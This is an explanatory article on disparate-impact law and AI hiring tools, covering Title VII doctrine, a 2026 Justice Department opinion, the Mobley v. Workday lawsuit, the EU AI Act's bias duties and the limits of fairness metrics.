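Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not by itself make a practice illegal. The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied it to Duke Power, which had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

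Congress wrote this doctrine into the statute in 1991. A case that goes to trial has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

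Bommasani and colleagues have strong evidence of disparities, which is relevant to the first step of the legal test. They had no evidence on whether the games predict performance, so they can't say how an employer would fare at the second step. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model was available, which would matter at the third.

The second step has often depended on the Uniform Guidelines, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. When a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines generally call for a *validation study*, which provides evidence that the procedure predicts or measures something important to the job. This evidence is especially useful for a puzzle game whose connection to the work isn't obvious.

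### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact liability in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

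The opinion's main argument is that an employer that can be liable for a disparity has a reason to adjust its decisions by race, because almost every hiring test affects some groups more than others. Its leading example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results, partly for fear of a disparate impact claim, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination.

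The Office would keep the three steps but change what each requires:

| Step | Uniform Guidelines | Opinion of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | If the whole selection process has an adverse impact, the employer examines which part is responsible | The applicant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity |
| Justification | The employer usually needs a validation study | Tests are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible link to the job fails |
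| Alternative | The employer looks for alternatives as part of the validation study | The applicant must prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost, and loses if this is reasonably debatable |

The change to the second step matters most for hiring software. The Office presumes that certain practices, including aptitude tests, are job-related, and a vendor could plausibly say that its games are aptitude tests. An employer could then defend a model without evidence that high scorers do the job better. The guidelines are burdensome, as the Office says, since one type of validation study has 34 "essential" items of documentation. That is a good reason for simplifying the paperwork, but not for assuming that an unexamined test works.

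In another passage, the Office considers even race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer trying to correct its models could face a claim for picking the one with the smallest racial gap. Yet it can also lose at the third step if it refuses an equally good model with a smaller gap.

The opinion still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer intended to discriminate. It doesn't address age claims, which fall under a different statute, and it doesn't bind judges. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) advises employers that the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents still apply, and that applicants and state agencies can still sue. On 30 June the EEOC withdrew two documents on voluntary affirmative action, which are separate from the Uniform Guidelines.

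A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. They pointed out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They objected that the Office relied heavily on Justice Scalia's opinion in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined, and offered no evidence that disparate impact law pushes employers into race-based decisions. They described the law as one of the few protections that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

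The critics have the better argument about the statute. Congress told employers to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is. Their claim about evidence is weaker, because New Haven did discard an exam. But the Court responded by requiring strong evidence of likely liability before an employer takes such a step, and left the doctrine in place.

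### Mobley v. Workday

With federal agencies withdrawing, private lawsuits have become more important. The leading one began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and a graduate of Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none, and that he received one rejection within an hour of applying at 12:55 a.m.

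Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the laws on employment discrimination did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024, holding that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. At the hearing, she had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were exempt as well, it seemed nobody would be liable.

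The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she later ruled that this group included people whom Workday's HiredScore tools had scored, ranked or screened.

On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring age-based disparate impact claims, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that claim, as Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports. In June she allowed claims under California's discrimination law because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal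 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that she let one plaintiff argue that the software used signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs now want to represent applicants nationwide, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Its arguments, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them, show how hard an outside audit can be:

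- There is no evidence that Workday's AI features scored most of those 15,000 people at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over did not include it.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs. A CV often contains clues, such as Mobley's graduation in 1995, but estimating ages from them would lead to further dispute. The comparison of employers is much weaker evidence for Workday. Most job applications fail, so unsuccessful applicants would report rejection and silence from employers with and without the features, even if the software made rejection more likely. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants progressed with the features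 and without them.

Workday also argues that each customer configures the tools and makes its own decisions, so a court would have to consider liability job by job. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since the same vendor's models had adverse impact in some positions and not in others. Measuring each position separately makes bias easier to find but may make it harder for applicants to sue together. But when Lin provisionally approved the group, she reasoned that common evidence can show whether Workday's system disadvantages people over 40. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

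The pymetrics figures are not evidence against Workday. Mobley's complaint alleged that Workday's tools integrated pymetrics, but the disputed features listed in Workday's latest filing are different. They compare CVs with job postings or find past applicants for recruiters.

### European duties and the limits of measurement

In the United States, enforcement mostly begins after somebody complains, whereas the European Union's AI Act places duties on developers in advance. The Act classes systems for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk, along with many used in welfare, credit and policing. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its developer must also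 limit the risk of feedback loops.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools. Even then, most developers of hiring software will assess their own compliance, so the Act relies heavily on internal audits, and it has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

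A company that has met these duties can still break discrimination law. EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Hilde Weerts how well fairness measures match such legal tests. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she answered that the two overlap, but that the measures can neither prove discrimination nor reliably prevent it. If a hiring algorithm selects more men than women, a measure gives the size of the gap. It doesn't determine whether the employer had a good reason, how the gap affects the women, or whom to count.

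The choice of which applicants to count can change the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply to be electricians, and the employer selects 200 men and 50 women. The selection rates are 20% and 10%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. Now suppose only 400 of the men and 100 of the women have an electrician's licence, including everyone selected. Among licensed applicants, the employer selected 50% of each sex, so the ratio is 1. The second calculation is better if the job requires a licence. If the work is mostly selling light fittings, the licence requirement may itself be the discriminatory practice, and counting only licensed applicants would hide it.

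Weerts is also sceptical of constraining a model to produce equal selection rates. She said there are "a billion ways" to equalise the rates, and that many have nothing to do with the reasons for wanting them equal.

The Institute advises organisations to assess such systems with a team that includes at least a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the field. Weerts has also worked with nearly thirty Dutch organisations, including government bodies and campaign groups, on a non-binding guideline for profiling algorithms. The Institute will have a formal role under the AI Act as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights. It has concluded from her report that regulators should look beyond a developer's bias measurements when they judge the risk of discrimination.
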